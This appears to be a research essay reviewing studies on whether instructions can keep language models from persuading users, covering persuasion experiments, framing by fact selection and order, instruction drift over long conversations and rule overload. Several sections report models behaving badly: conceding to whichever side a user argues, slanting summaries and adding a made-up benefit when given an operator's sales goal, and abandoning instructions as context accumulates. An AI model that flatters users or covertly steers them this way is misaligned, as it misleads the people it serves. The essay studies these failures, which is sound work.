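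In the Claude 3 models, the subject was still detectable in the final layer, where it could influence the choice of token, but in Opus 4.1, a later model, it had faded to the ordinary level by that layer. So a forbidden idea can be active in the middle of a network without affecting the output. However, the prompt supplied the sentence, so the models had no reason to mention aquariums, and the experiment is weak evidence about how they handle a question that invites the forbidden answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses the white bear to explain why a model told not to reveal an answer it knows may still lean towards it.

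### From words to arguments

None of these studies tested an instruction not to argue for a conclusion, so applying their results to an instruction not to persuade is an inference, though a reasonable one in some respects. If a model would recommend the same laptop in nine replies out of ten, that recommendation may act like a word with a pressure of 0.9. The instruction would have to shift a lot of probability to other replies, and it might not shift enough.

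But a model can argue for a conclusion in a great many ways, so there is no single token to suppress, as there was with "Paris". The closest analogue of semantic pressure is the total probability of all the replies that argue for the conclusion. Suppose a model has ten ways of arguing for rent control, each with a probability of 5%, and gives balanced replies the other half of the time. If an instruction removes one of the ten arguments and the remaining replies keep their proportions, the chance of a one-sided reply falls only from 50% to about 47%. Removing nine still leaves a chance of about 9%. The instruction has to make all these arguments less likely at once, which requires the model to recognise what they have in common.

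The Taboo experiment shows that a model can convey an idea without its usual words. People who read the models' descriptions named the target 23% of the time when the prompt told the models which words to avoid. When software instead blocked those words by setting the logits of their tokens to minus infinity, people guessed correctly 38% of the time. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking pushed the models towards more precise paraphrases, while the instruction made them cautious and vague. With eight people guessing, the size of the difference is uncertain. The models were also trying to convey the idea, which a model told not to persuade should not be doing. But the result makes it doubtful that a list of banned phrases such as "you should" would do much to stop a model from arguing.

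Arguments may also be easier to suppress than the words Rana studied. A model that answers in one word has to comply at that word, but one that writes several paragraphs can choose a balanced structure at the start and follow it. GPT-5.4 followed such a structure when Stray and colleagues asked for one paragraph per side. And where developers have trained a model to be even-handed, as on elections, the pressure is presumably low before the operator adds any instructions.

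Rana's curve gives a rough prediction for persuasion. Chang and colleagues found that the same Qwen model, without any instruction to persuade, tried to convince sceptical users of harmless facts 91% of the time and of conspiracy theories 23% of the time. If those rates worked like semantic pressure, a directive not to persuade would leave persuasion attempts in 39% of replies about harmless facts and 9% of replies about conspiracy theories. There is no good reason to trust these numbers, since the curve describes single words. Rerunning the benchmark with the directive added would show whether arguments follow a similar pattern.

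### How small risks add up

To include something, a model only has to do it once, anywhere in the reply. To avoid something, it has to hold back everywhere. A long answer has many openings, meaning places where the model could start to argue, such as the first sentence, the choice of an example or the closing line. If there are n openings, each with an independent chance p of a lapse, the risk adds up as it does over the replies in a long conversation:

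P(at least one lapse) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 5% chance of arguing at each of 20 openings in an answer, the chance that it argues at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The same arithmetic helps when the model is asked to include something. If it has a 5% chance of mentioning a requested fact at each of 20 points, it will mention that fact in about 64% of answers.

Independence is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If lapses always came together, so that a reply had either 20 or none, the chance of at least one would be only 5%. If no reply ever had more than one, it would be 100%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in long automated tasks, gives a formula that doesn't need the assumption:

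P(no lapse) = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ)

Here λₜ is the chance of a lapse at opening t, given no earlier lapse. If a model that has stayed balanced for three paragraphs becomes more likely to stay balanced in the fourth, λₜ falls as the reply goes on and the total risk is below 64%.

Nobody seems to have measured λ for persuasion, but other tasks give some idea of how misleading it can be to assume that errors are independent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests models on chains of dependent software tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks when it did them one at a time, which would imply a 35% success rate over 20 tasks if errors were independent. It actually completed 72.7% of the 20-task chains. That figure is rough, with a plausible range of 45% to 91%, and part of the gap may come from how the benchmark grades chains, but the 35% prediction was clearly too low.

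Errors can also cluster without much changing the chance that at least one occurs. In the reasoning traces that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) examined, models made a mistake in 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed a mistake. At those rates, a run of 20 steps has about a 47% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 49% if errors were independent and had the same average rate. Clustering mostly affects how many more errors follow the first, but a single error is enough to break a strict ban on verdicts. Under a ban on one-sided argument, the model can still recover by adding the other side later in the reply.

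Some of the dependence may come from the prompt. When Vasileva gave models five attempts at the same task, they gained only about two fifths of what independent attempts would have produced, because they tended to repeat the same failure. If persuasion works similarly, a model that answers a question with an argument once will probably do so again, and regenerating the reply will help an operator less than the formula suggests.

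The openings for persuasion in a reply are also unlikely to carry equal risk. If a model has learned to end with a recommendation, it may be most likely to lapse in the closing line. Suppose that 19 openings each have a 1% chance of a lapse and the closing line has a 40% chance. The chance of at least one lapse is then about 50%, compared with about 17% without the closing line.

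## Can a model obey the instruction and still lead the reader to a conclusion?

Lapses can be counted only if someone can recognise them. A reply can contain no verdict, no "you should" and no loaded words, and still leave the reader in little doubt about what to think. The model may have written towards a conclusion without stating it, or the facts it chose may have been persuasive in themselves.

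### Writing towards a known answer

The best measurements of a hidden conclusion's influence come from research on training data. Developers who want to teach a model to reason often have questions (Q) and good answers (A), but no record of the reasoning (R) that connects them. They can show a model the question and answer and ask it to write the reasoning. The model may then justify the answer instead of working it out. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* introduces three measures of how strongly a visible answer shapes the reasoning.

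The first measure is word overlap, the share of the answer's words that turn up in the reasoning. It ignores common words and words already in the question, and gives rare words more weight:

overlap = Σ weight(w) × min(n_R(w), n_A(w)) / Σ weight(w) × n_A(w)

Here n_R(w) and n_A(w) are the number of times the word w appears in the reasoning and in the answer.

The second is the answer's hold on each step. Entropy, written H, measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. It is zero when one token is certain and grows as more tokens become plausible. The hold is the average drop in entropy when the model can see the answer:

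hold = average over steps of [H(next token | Q, R so far) − H(next token | Q, A, R so far)]

Suppose that without the answer, a model gives two tokens a 50% chance each, so its entropy is 1 bit. If adding the answer raises one token's chance to 90%, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. The hold at that step is the difference, 0.53 bits.

The third measure, recoverability, is how far the reasoning helps someone predict the answer. If ℓ is the average log probability of the answer's tokens, then

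recoverability = (ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)) / −ℓ(A | Q)

with anything below 0 counted as 0. If each of the answer's tokens has a probability of 1/4 given the question alone and 1/2 given the reasoning as well, recoverability is 0.5.

The researchers tested a small Alibaba model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on 5,000 examples per method. In one condition, they told it to reason step by step but "not reveal the answer until the end", and in another they added threats to that instruction. In a third, the model first wrote a skeleton, a list of steps with labels such as planning or inference, which described each step without its result ("calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5"). It then wrote the full reasoning from the skeleton. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and reasoning written without seeing the answer scores near 0.

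| Method | Word overlap | Hold on each step | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| "Do not reveal the answer" | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The instruction slightly reduced word overlap and recoverability, but increased how strongly the answer influenced each step by about a tenth. When the model wrote a skeleton first, all three fell, even though it could still see the answer.

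The researchers think that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, as in the white bear experiments. That is possible, but the measure doesn't show whether it does. The gap could also widen because text that avoids stating an answer is harder for a model to predict without information about what comes next.

The evidence for the increase is weaker than it looks. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the answer's hold rose by only 1.2 points. The researchers had also started with a different measure of how the answer affects the writing process, but dropped it after a more careful rerun showed almost no difference between the plain instruction and no instruction. They had good reasons to drop it, including its heavy dependence on text length, but results from a measure chosen after the first one failed are weaker evidence. The safer conclusion is that the instruction did not loosen the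 answer's hold. Consistent with this, two LLM judges that saw the answers rated the reasoning as about equally answer-driven with and without the instruction.

#### What carries over to persuasion

A model that favours rent control but is instructed not to argue for it is in a similar position. Searching its reply for "the city should" only tests word overlap, and the model could pass while its preference still determined which point came next. Recoverability here means whether someone who reads only the reply can guess which side the model favours.

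But the model in the experiment was given a particular answer and had to reach it. Reasoning that gave no clue to the answer would have been useless, so being able to recover the answer from it to some extent was a sign of success. The instruction also only postponed the answer, while an instruction not to persuade removes the task of reaching one. A model asked about rent control usually has no answer in its context, and any lean comes from training. The comparison is closest when an operator's prompt contains a conclusion, such as a bank's prompt that calls its savings account the best on the market and then tells the model not to recommend it. No people read the reasoning in the experiment, so the study can't show whether a hidden answer changes anyone's mind.

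### Why information persuades

Researchers need human participants to answer this question, and the largest experiments suggest that a model can change people's opinions mainly by supplying facts. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is the full report of the UK study of 19 models that Simon describes. The study included three experiments with 76,977 participants and covered 707 political issues.

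The researchers randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies to each conversation. A basic prompt, "Be as persuasive as you can", shifted opinion by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with the control group. A prompt to focus on facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Appealing to the listener's own moral values and holding a long, sympathetic conversation about their experiences, two techniques that campaigners use, both shifted opinion less than the basic prompt.

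Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between all the conditions they tested, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers. The researchers randomised the strategies but not the number of claims, so part of this link may come from other changes that occur when a model concentrates on evidence, such as a change in tone.

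When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5 had a similar drop in accuracy. The errors seem to have been a by-product rather than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

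Newer models may make even more checkable claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot given the same persuasion prompt averaged 2.01 per message, about 2.9 times the earlier average. The newer model is the obvious explanation, although the two studies differ in other ways.

#### Beating expert persuaders

Information also explains much of a more recent result. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control conversation, and the models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

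The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. In a second experiment, the researchers limited a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and its advantage over debaters who had since practised against the AI disappeared. The people it tried to persuade rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. They also felt less understood, but that drop was only about half as large.

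The limit reduced length, speed and information together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. The number of claims does seem to matter more than the number of words, because it was more closely associated with persuasion when the researchers included both in the same analysis. The share of the information that was false had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

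Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is a reason not to exaggerate the harm of any one conversation, but even a brief effect could still change the vote of someone who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure the night before voting.

#### Taking the facts away

All these models were trying to persuade. An operator also needs to know what happens when a model only informs. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) came close to testing this. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, then rated it again after three rounds of messages with GPT-4. The instructions to GPT-4 varied.

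| GPT-4's instructions | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Persuade the user that the theory is unsupported | 10.9 points |
| The same, as briefly as possible | 13.8 points |
| Inform the user about the evidence | 11.6 points |
| Persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Giving GPT-4 the goal of informing people instead of persuading them made no detectable difference to how persuasive it was. It did much less to build rapport when it was only informing, but it used about as much evidence. Each of these groups had only about 130 people, except the first, which had 333, so the experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences of at least six or seven points. It could have missed a somewhat weaker effect from informing. That effect is very unlikely to have been less than half as strong as the effect of persuading.

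The informing prompt, however, did not tell GPT-4 to avoid persuasion. It asked the model to explain why particular claims were true or false and what this meant for the theory as a whole. That required a verdict, so a model that followed the prompt would violate the directive not to persuade, even on its weakest reading.

In the version without facts, GPT-4 still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false, but it could support this only with things like stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. Belief fell by 3.8 points. In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who talked about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. A verdict without evidence therefore seems to have little effect, and an operator who bans only verdicts may be removing one of the least persuasive parts of the answer. This isn't certain, because no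 group received the evidence without a verdict, which is the combination such a ban would produce.

A word limit would not necessarily help either. When Costello and colleagues asked GPT-4 to be brief, it wrote about half as many words but kept two thirds of its claims, and it persuaded just as well. In the contest with debaters, the limited model wrote less than a fifth as much per message and kept only a third of its claims, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, or nearly a third. Shorter answers seem to persuade less when they leave out enough information, but the missing information also makes them less useful.

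### Opinions and actions

An operator may care more about what users do next than about what they think, and the two can differ. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 people in the UK to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

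Of the eight strategies in that experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best at changing their opinion of the petition but the worst at getting them to sign it. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies. Across conditions, how much people said they had learned closely tracked the change in opinion but not the change in signing.

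The researchers suggest that changing minds and getting people to act are different tasks. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. One experiment had only 15 conditions and the other had eight, so the finding of no correlation between the two effects is imprecise. The increase of 16 points is also large, so information did affect behaviour, and in every case the model was trying to get a signature.

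A test of opinions could miss a way that a chatbot about a ballot measure influences the vote. A reply that ends "polling stations close at 8 p.m., so plan when you will go" gives no argument for either side, but it could still change the result if the model gave that reminder only to people who sounded sympathetic to the measure.

### Leaning through selection and order

If facts persuade, a model can favour a side by choosing which facts to give and where to put them. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested this with 160 invented decisions, such as whether a family should choose a particular health insurance plan. They gave each model six unlabelled facts, three in favour and three against, and asked for a short summary. The system prompt either was neutral or gave the model an institutional role and a goal, such as increasing enrolment in the plan.

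Even with a goal, the 12 models included about 99% of the facts on each side, but they put favourable facts earlier and described the facts in more flattering words. In a random pair of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the favourable one was about 11 percentage points more likely to come first when the model had a goal. An LLM judge, which agreed with a human check on 79 of 100 examples, also rated the wording of all 12 models as more favourable with a goal.

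In the insurance example, the family could have to pay up to $8,900 a year. The neutral summary gave the figure. The other summary presented it as "just $8,900", described the lack of cover outside the plan's network as an "emergency safety net", and ended with an instruction to enrol today. It also included a made-up benefit, that the restriction kept premiums low.

But the neutral summary may not have been neutral. It ended with a "key consideration" that the high limit and lack of outside cover made costs unpredictable, although the same limit caps what the family can pay for covered care. A nervous reader might well decide against the plan. Giannouris and colleagues measure only the change from each model's neutral summary, so they miss any lean already in that summary.

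Two annotators compared pairs of summaries without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. Among the pairs with the largest measured shifts, they judged the summary written with a goal more misleading 56% of the time, compared with 14% among the pairs with the smallest shifts. This suggests that readers can notice what the measure detects, though far from always.

Accurate facts can support a false conclusion. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told a model to increase people's belief in a conspiracy theory using only accurate information. This restriction made the model much less persuasive, and it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began presenting the facts. Belief still rose somewhat. The model could still emphasise suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them.

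#### Two true replies about rent control

The insurance summaries differ in wording as well as order, but selection and order alone can lead a reader to a conclusion. Suppose a city proposes to limit rent increases to 3% a year in older buildings, and every sentence in the following two replies is true.

> The limit would apply to about 40,000 flats. Tenants who stay would pay less than they would without the limit. Fewer tenants would have to leave the neighbourhood when rents rise. Newer buildings are exempt, so developers could still set their own rents there. Some owners would probably sell their flats instead of letting them.

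> The limit would apply to about 40,000 flats. Some owners would probably sell their flats instead of letting them. People looking for a flat would then have fewer to choose from. The limit would protect tenants with high incomes as well as those with low ones. Tenants who stay in their flats would pay less than they would without the limit.

Both replies mention points for and against the limit, and neither gives a verdict or uses a loaded word. They share three sentences. But the first reply has three points in favour and one against, while the second has one in favour and three against, and each leaves its single opposing point until last. Someone who read only the first would probably view the proposal more favourably than someone who read only the second.

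The effect of one such reply is probably small. If each claim shifted opinion by 0.30 points, as in the 19-model study, and claims on opposite sides cancelled out, two extra claims for one side would shift opinion by 0.6 points out of 100. Nobody has tested whether claims cancel out this way. On the same assumptions, a long conversation with 20 extra claims for one side would shift opinion by 6 points, more than half the shift that models in that study produced with the information prompt.

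Combining the two replies gives seven statements, three for each side and one neutral. This mostly fixes the selection, but it doesn't settle the order or what else to include. For example, landlords might spend less on repairs, or tenants might feel safer complaining about them. Someone has to decide which facts matter enough to include, and a model's lean can affect that decision too.

### Balanced selection and false balance

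Even a reply with all seven statements could fail the strictest reading of the directive, that nobody's view may change. An operator who enforced that reading would get a chatbot that was safe only when it had nothing useful to tell people. Under that reading, the conspiracy conversation in which GPT-4 withheld all the evidence would wrongly rank above the one in which it explained what was known, because belief moved least in the first.

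A more workable demand concerns what the reply contains. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public statements, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one that the evidence and context warrant. By this definition, a reply can mislead even if every sentence is true, but changing a reader's mind is not in itself misleading. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists more specific faults of selection, including citing only the facts that suit one side, leaving out the background needed to understand an event, and dwelling on a policy's costs while ignoring its benefits. The first rent-control reply has a similar fault, since it dwells on the policy's benefits and ignores its costs. A model can look for such faults in its own draft.

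The usual worry about asking for balance is that the model will overdo it and produce false balance, presenting an established finding and its fringe rejection as about equally credible. A user who asks whether vaccines cause autism could get one paragraph for each side. Even if the reply took no side and each paragraph accurately reported what some people believe, it would mislead the user by suggesting that scientists are divided.

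Models don't seem to drift readily into false balance on settled science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that they do not do so when a user sounds sceptical. But pressure from a sceptical user is different from an operator's instruction to take no side, which a model could reasonably interpret as a request to give both sides equal space. The operator can avoid this by limiting the instruction to questions on which informed people disagree, much as Anthropic does in its rules for Claude.

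Many questions contain both kinds of disagreement. People may disagree about whether a rent limit reduces the number of flats to let, which is a question about evidence, and about whether protecting current tenants justifies that reduction, which depends on what they value. If good studies of similar limits mostly found that the supply of flats fell, a balanced reply should say so plainly, even though this helps opponents of the limit, and let the user decide whether the protection justifies the loss. Giving equal space to the claim that supply never falls would be false balance.

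The model could still favour one side, because it now decides what the evidence shows. If it is wrong about the studies, its reply will be wrong too. But an operator can check a claim like "most studies found that supply fell" against the studies.

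## Does the instruction hold through long conversations and competing demands?

Most of the experiments so far tested a single reply or a short exchange. A real conversation can run to dozens of replies, and by then the operator's instruction is a few lines at the top of a long text. The instruction competes with the model's earlier replies, the operator's other rules and the user's arguments.

### The model's own earlier replies

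A model's replies, like most text, usually continue as they began. If an assistant's last ten replies were in French, the next one probably will be too, even if the user asked for Russian at the start. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) measures how strong this tendency is.

In each test, the user's first message gave an instruction for the whole conversation, such as to translate every question into Russian. Between one and 50 scripted exchanges followed, in which the assistant did something else, such as translating into French. The model then answered a new question, and the researchers recorded whether it followed the instruction or the pattern in the scripted replies. They tested 13 models on 16 instructions. Some required the same fixed answer every time, such as "USA" when the scripted replies had all been "EU". Others required a full text, such as a translation,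 a piece of code or an answer in a particular persona.

| Model | Compliance, fixed answers | Compliance, full texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Hermes-4 70B, no reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Average of all 13 | 27% | 43% |

These figures are averages over all conversation lengths. With fixed answers, nearly every model followed the instruction after one contrary reply, but after three, only six of the 13 still did so more than half the time. With full texts, the models followed it for longer. GPT-5.2 dropped to following it half the time only after 43 contrary replies, and Claude Opus 4.6 after 22.

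To find out why full texts did better, Camassa and Shiller gave three of the models two further tasks. One was to label each question "science" or "humanities", which requires reading the question but produces one word. The other was to ignore the question and write a few sentences on a fixed topic, such as animals. GPT-5.2 complied 17% of the time on the labelling task and 79% to 94% of the time on the fixed-topic task, depending on the topic. Google's Gemma-3 27B showed a similar but smaller difference. Models therefore seem to keep following an instruction more because their replies vary in wording than because they have to think about the question. Llama 3.3 did better on the labelling task, though, so this explanation rests on two models. If it is right, models may be more likely to keep following a directive not to persuade, because replies about rent control vary a great deal.

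The content of the instruction mattered too, at least for fixed answers. Models kept to "I love being helpful" in 32% of tests and to "I hate being helpful" in 18%. For Claude Opus 4.6, compliance was 87% when the instruction agreed with its training or with the facts and 6% when it did not. But when the models had to work a liking or dislike for being helpful into a full text, the average difference shrank to four points, and Kimi K2 complied more often with the instruction to dislike it, by 51 points. This evidence gives only weak support to the idea that an instruction not to persuade would last longer on elections, where developers already train for balance, than on laptops.

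Training affects how often a model follows the instruction. The researchers compared versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, from three successive stages of post-training. On full texts, the version with only supervised fine-tuning complied 4% of the time. Preference training raised this to 22%, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards added nothing. After a single contrary reply, the version with only supervised fine-tuning complied in 30% of tests, and the preference-trained version in 94%.

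Reasoning before answering helped more, raising GPT-5.2's compliance on full texts from 57% to 92% and Hermes-4's from 4% to 60%. Hermes-4 still failed in some tests, and its written reasoning shows how. In one test, the reasoning mentioned that the user had asked for Russian but that every answer so far was in French, and concluded that the user had probably meant French. That inference is understandable, since the user had never objected. In another, the reasoning concluded that every answer should be "USA", but the model answered "EU".

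An operator can't find out how a model will behave by asking it. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of tests with fixed answers, but it followed the instruction in 93%.

This suggests that one persuasive reply may make others more likely. Suppose a chatbot recommends voting for rent control in its fourth reply, and the user doesn't comment on it. The context now contains both an instruction not to argue and an example of arguing. One example would seldom override the instruction in a well-trained model, but each further lapse would strengthen the pattern. By the same mechanism, starting with 20 balanced replies should help a model stay balanced.

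Camassa and Shiller call their setting artificial, and it is harsher than most real conversations because every earlier reply broke the rule. The scripted replies also pushed the instruction further back in the context, which may itself weaken compliance. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, tested the effect of distance separately by inserting harmless exchanges between a system prompt and a user request that conflicted with it. In one test, the system prompt told Google's Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and the user asked for French. The model kept to English in 62% of cases with one inserted exchange and in none with eight.

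That result is extreme. On a broader set of rules, such as those about bullet points and word counts, the same model's failures also rose with distance but stayed fairly rare. Even in the language test, Gemma almost always detected the conflict when the researchers asked it to look for one. So the model still had access to the instruction but failed to apply it while answering.

### How many rules can a model follow at once?

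Besides the directive not to persuade, the prompt for a city's chatbot might set a word limit and a reading level, forbid legal advice and require a phone number at the end. Vasileva measured what happens to compliance as rules accumulate. If k is the number of rules, the average chance that a model follows any one of them is about

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each added rule therefore lowers compliance with the others to about 92% of its previous level. The chance of following all of them at once falls much faster, roughly as

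e^(−0.376k) + 0.003

| Number of rules | Chance of following each | Chance of following all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 69% |
| 4 | 56% | 23% |
| 8 | 41% | 5% |
| 12 | 29% | 1% |

The table gives values from the fitted curves, which is why the two columns differ slightly even for a single rule.

Vasileva found that breaking one rule made breaking another only slightly more likely, so the chance of following every rule is nearly the product of the chances of following each one. At 41% per rule, that would be less than 0.1% for eight rules, but the models completed 5.7% of eight-rule tasks. Much of the gap probably comes from averaging over very different models. A model that follows each rule 90% of the time will follow all eight in 43% of cases, while one that follows each rule 30% of the time will almost never follow all eight.

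The models differed a lot. GPT-5.5 followed every rule at least half the time with up to six rules, and Claude 4.7 Opus did so with up to five. Twelve of the 15 models were following every rule less than half the time by the third rule. Each extra rule reduced compliance with the others by about 2% for Claude 4.7 Opus, compared with 28% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

These numbers are a poor forecast for operators, because many of the rules were deliberately awkward, such as making each sentence longer than the last, and eight ordinary requests would be easier to follow. The differences between types of rule are more informative. Adding rules reduced compliance far more for rules that a model has to track throughout the reply, such as an exact word count, than for the ban on a single word. A ban on verdicts is somewhat like the word ban, because the model can comply by leaving a sentence out, but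 even-handedness is more like the word count, because every new sentence can upset the balance. If the comparison holds, a chatbot with an overloaded prompt might keep withholding its verdict while its explanations became one-sided.

Some rules also contradict each other. Vasileva included tasks that no reply could complete, such as using the word "telephone" while avoiding the letter "e". In these conflicts, the models included the required word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. But when a ban on digits clashed with a demand for numbers that added up to a given total, they obeyed the ban 91% of the time. An operator who asks for "clear recommendations" in one line and "no arguing for a conclusion" in another creates the same sort of conflict, and these results don't show which line a model would follow.

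### When the user argues back

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, ranging from abortion and gun access to homeopathy and the existence of God. A language model played the user. In some conversations, it kept asking for the assistant's opinion. In others, it never asked but argued for one side with growing force. After five turns, an LLM judge decided whether the assistant's last reply supported the claim under discussion, opposed it, stayed neutral or refused to engage.

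One experiment used 55 combinations of assistant and topic in which the assistant had stayed neutral with an undecided user. In new conversations, the user argued for one side or the other, and the assistant ended on the user's side in 77% to 84% of them, depending on which of three models played the user. The weakest model did nearly as well as the strongest, so the quality of the arguments evidently mattered little. Assistants that had started with an opinion were harder to persuade, but the user still reversed that opinion in 59% to 71% of conversations.

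Some of these changes are noise, since the verdicts matched only 79% of the time when the team ran the same conversations twice. But random changes would go in both directions, and most of these moved toward the user's side. The judge also counted an assistant as taking a side if it conceded the user's arguments without stating an opinion. That is the right rule for testing a directive not to persuade, because a reply that only concedes is still one-sided. In a published conversation about abortion, Claude Opus 4.6 began by acknowledging the user's "central points", and by the fourth turn it was telling the user, "I'll stop playing devil's advocate".

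Assistants often gave opposite answers when the same user took opposite sides. The median assistant did this on 50% of topics when the user asked for an opinion and 79% when the user argued. When the user argued, the rate ranged from 8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 95% for Llama 4 Maverick. Haiku's low rate shows that giving in is not inevitable, but Haiku was not neutral on most topics. On about 61% of them it took or leaned towards the same side whatever the user argued, and on about another 21% it argued against whichever side the user took. An operator who wants neutrality therefore has to check for more than resistance to pressure.

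None of these assistants were instructed to stay neutral, so the study shows how easily assistants lose neutrality by default. It does not measure how well an instruction would prevent this.

#### Pressure from documents

A model's answers can change without anyone arguing with it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, gave them a task and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed its answer on 55% of questions about moral dilemmas and safety. It changed its answer on 73% when the other model tried to persuade it with information. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer on about a quarter of the questions in both cases.

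The researchers chose questions on which models tended to disagree, and a model that was nearly undecided could switch sides after slight pressure. But GPT-5 also moved by about 29 points on a 0-to-100 scale, so these switches can't all have been small shifts by a nearly undecided model.

In tests where other models only read, Grok 4 changed its answer on 27% of political questions after reading long texts from the opposing side, and GPT-5 on 13.5%. When the models did their own web research instead, none changed more than 11% of its answers. The team also tested actions, such as whether a model asked to choose cutlery picked disposable plastic. In the persuasion experiments, stated views shifted within the first few rounds, while actions kept shifting as the conversation grew longer.

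This matters for chatbots that look things up. If a city's chatbot loads a long report by a landlords' association to answer a question about repairs, its later answers about rent control might lean towards landlords, even though neither the user nor the operator has argued for anything.

#### Real people

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) measured how much people and a language model each shifted their positions during a conversation. They recruited 266 Americans to consider topics such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. About two thirds debated their topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to oppose whatever the participant believed. The rest read a fixed statement of the opposing view. The researchers recorded opinions on a five-point scale and counted shifts in either direction.

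| Condition | Average change in people | Average change in GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | n/a |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Chatbot with the participant's personal details | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Most of the change in people's views also occurred without a chatbot. GPT-4o moved further than the people did, even though it was supposed to hold an assigned position. In 89 of the 166 chatbot conversations, the gap between the person and the model narrowed mainly because the model moved, and in 36 mainly because the person did. Part of the model's movement may have been a return to the view it would have given without an assigned position, but the study did not measure that view. Participants noticed much less convergence than the ratings showed, so users may not realise that a chatbot has moved towards their view.

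### Giving in and persuading

When two users with opposite views ask the same question, a model that gives in agrees with each of them, while a model that persuades leads both towards its own conclusion.

| Model's behaviour | Reply to a supporter of rent control | Reply to an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in | Argues for it | Argues against it |
| Persuades in favour | Argues for it | Argues for it |
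| Stays neutral | Explains both sides | Explains both sides |

The first two models both break the ban on one-sided argument, but the harm differs. The supporter who hears her own view repeated may keep the same opinion but hold it more firmly and have new arguments for it. A study that measured only whether users switched sides would miss this. A study that averaged the model's replies over all users would also miss it, because the replies to supporters and opponents would cancel out.

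The two faults can occur in the same model. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) compares a model's advice to a user who leans towards its own answer with its advice to a user who leans against it. In some of the published pairs, both replies have the same even-handed framing and state no disagreement, yet LLM judges rated both as leaning towards the model's answer, slightly more so in the reply to the user who disagreed. These are selected examples, and they don't contradict the results of Nogueira and colleagues, because a user who mentions a leaning and asks for advice puts much less pressure on a model than one who argues for five turns.

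### "But what do you really think?"

Suppose an operator forbids a chatbot to give opinions on ballot measures, and a user who has read both sides of a rent control measure asks the chatbot what it thinks. Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, the chatbot should follow the operator's instruction, and in most single-message tests, chatbots do.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conversations in which the user's request conflicted with the system prompt. On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time. They did best on limits to what they could discuss or how they could judge it, which they followed 93.8% of the time. The rule closest to a ban on opinions was one against disparagement, which they followed 96.4% of the time. The models followed the system prompt slightly more often when users asked outright for something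 forbidden (85.8%) than when users asked indirectly (83.1%).

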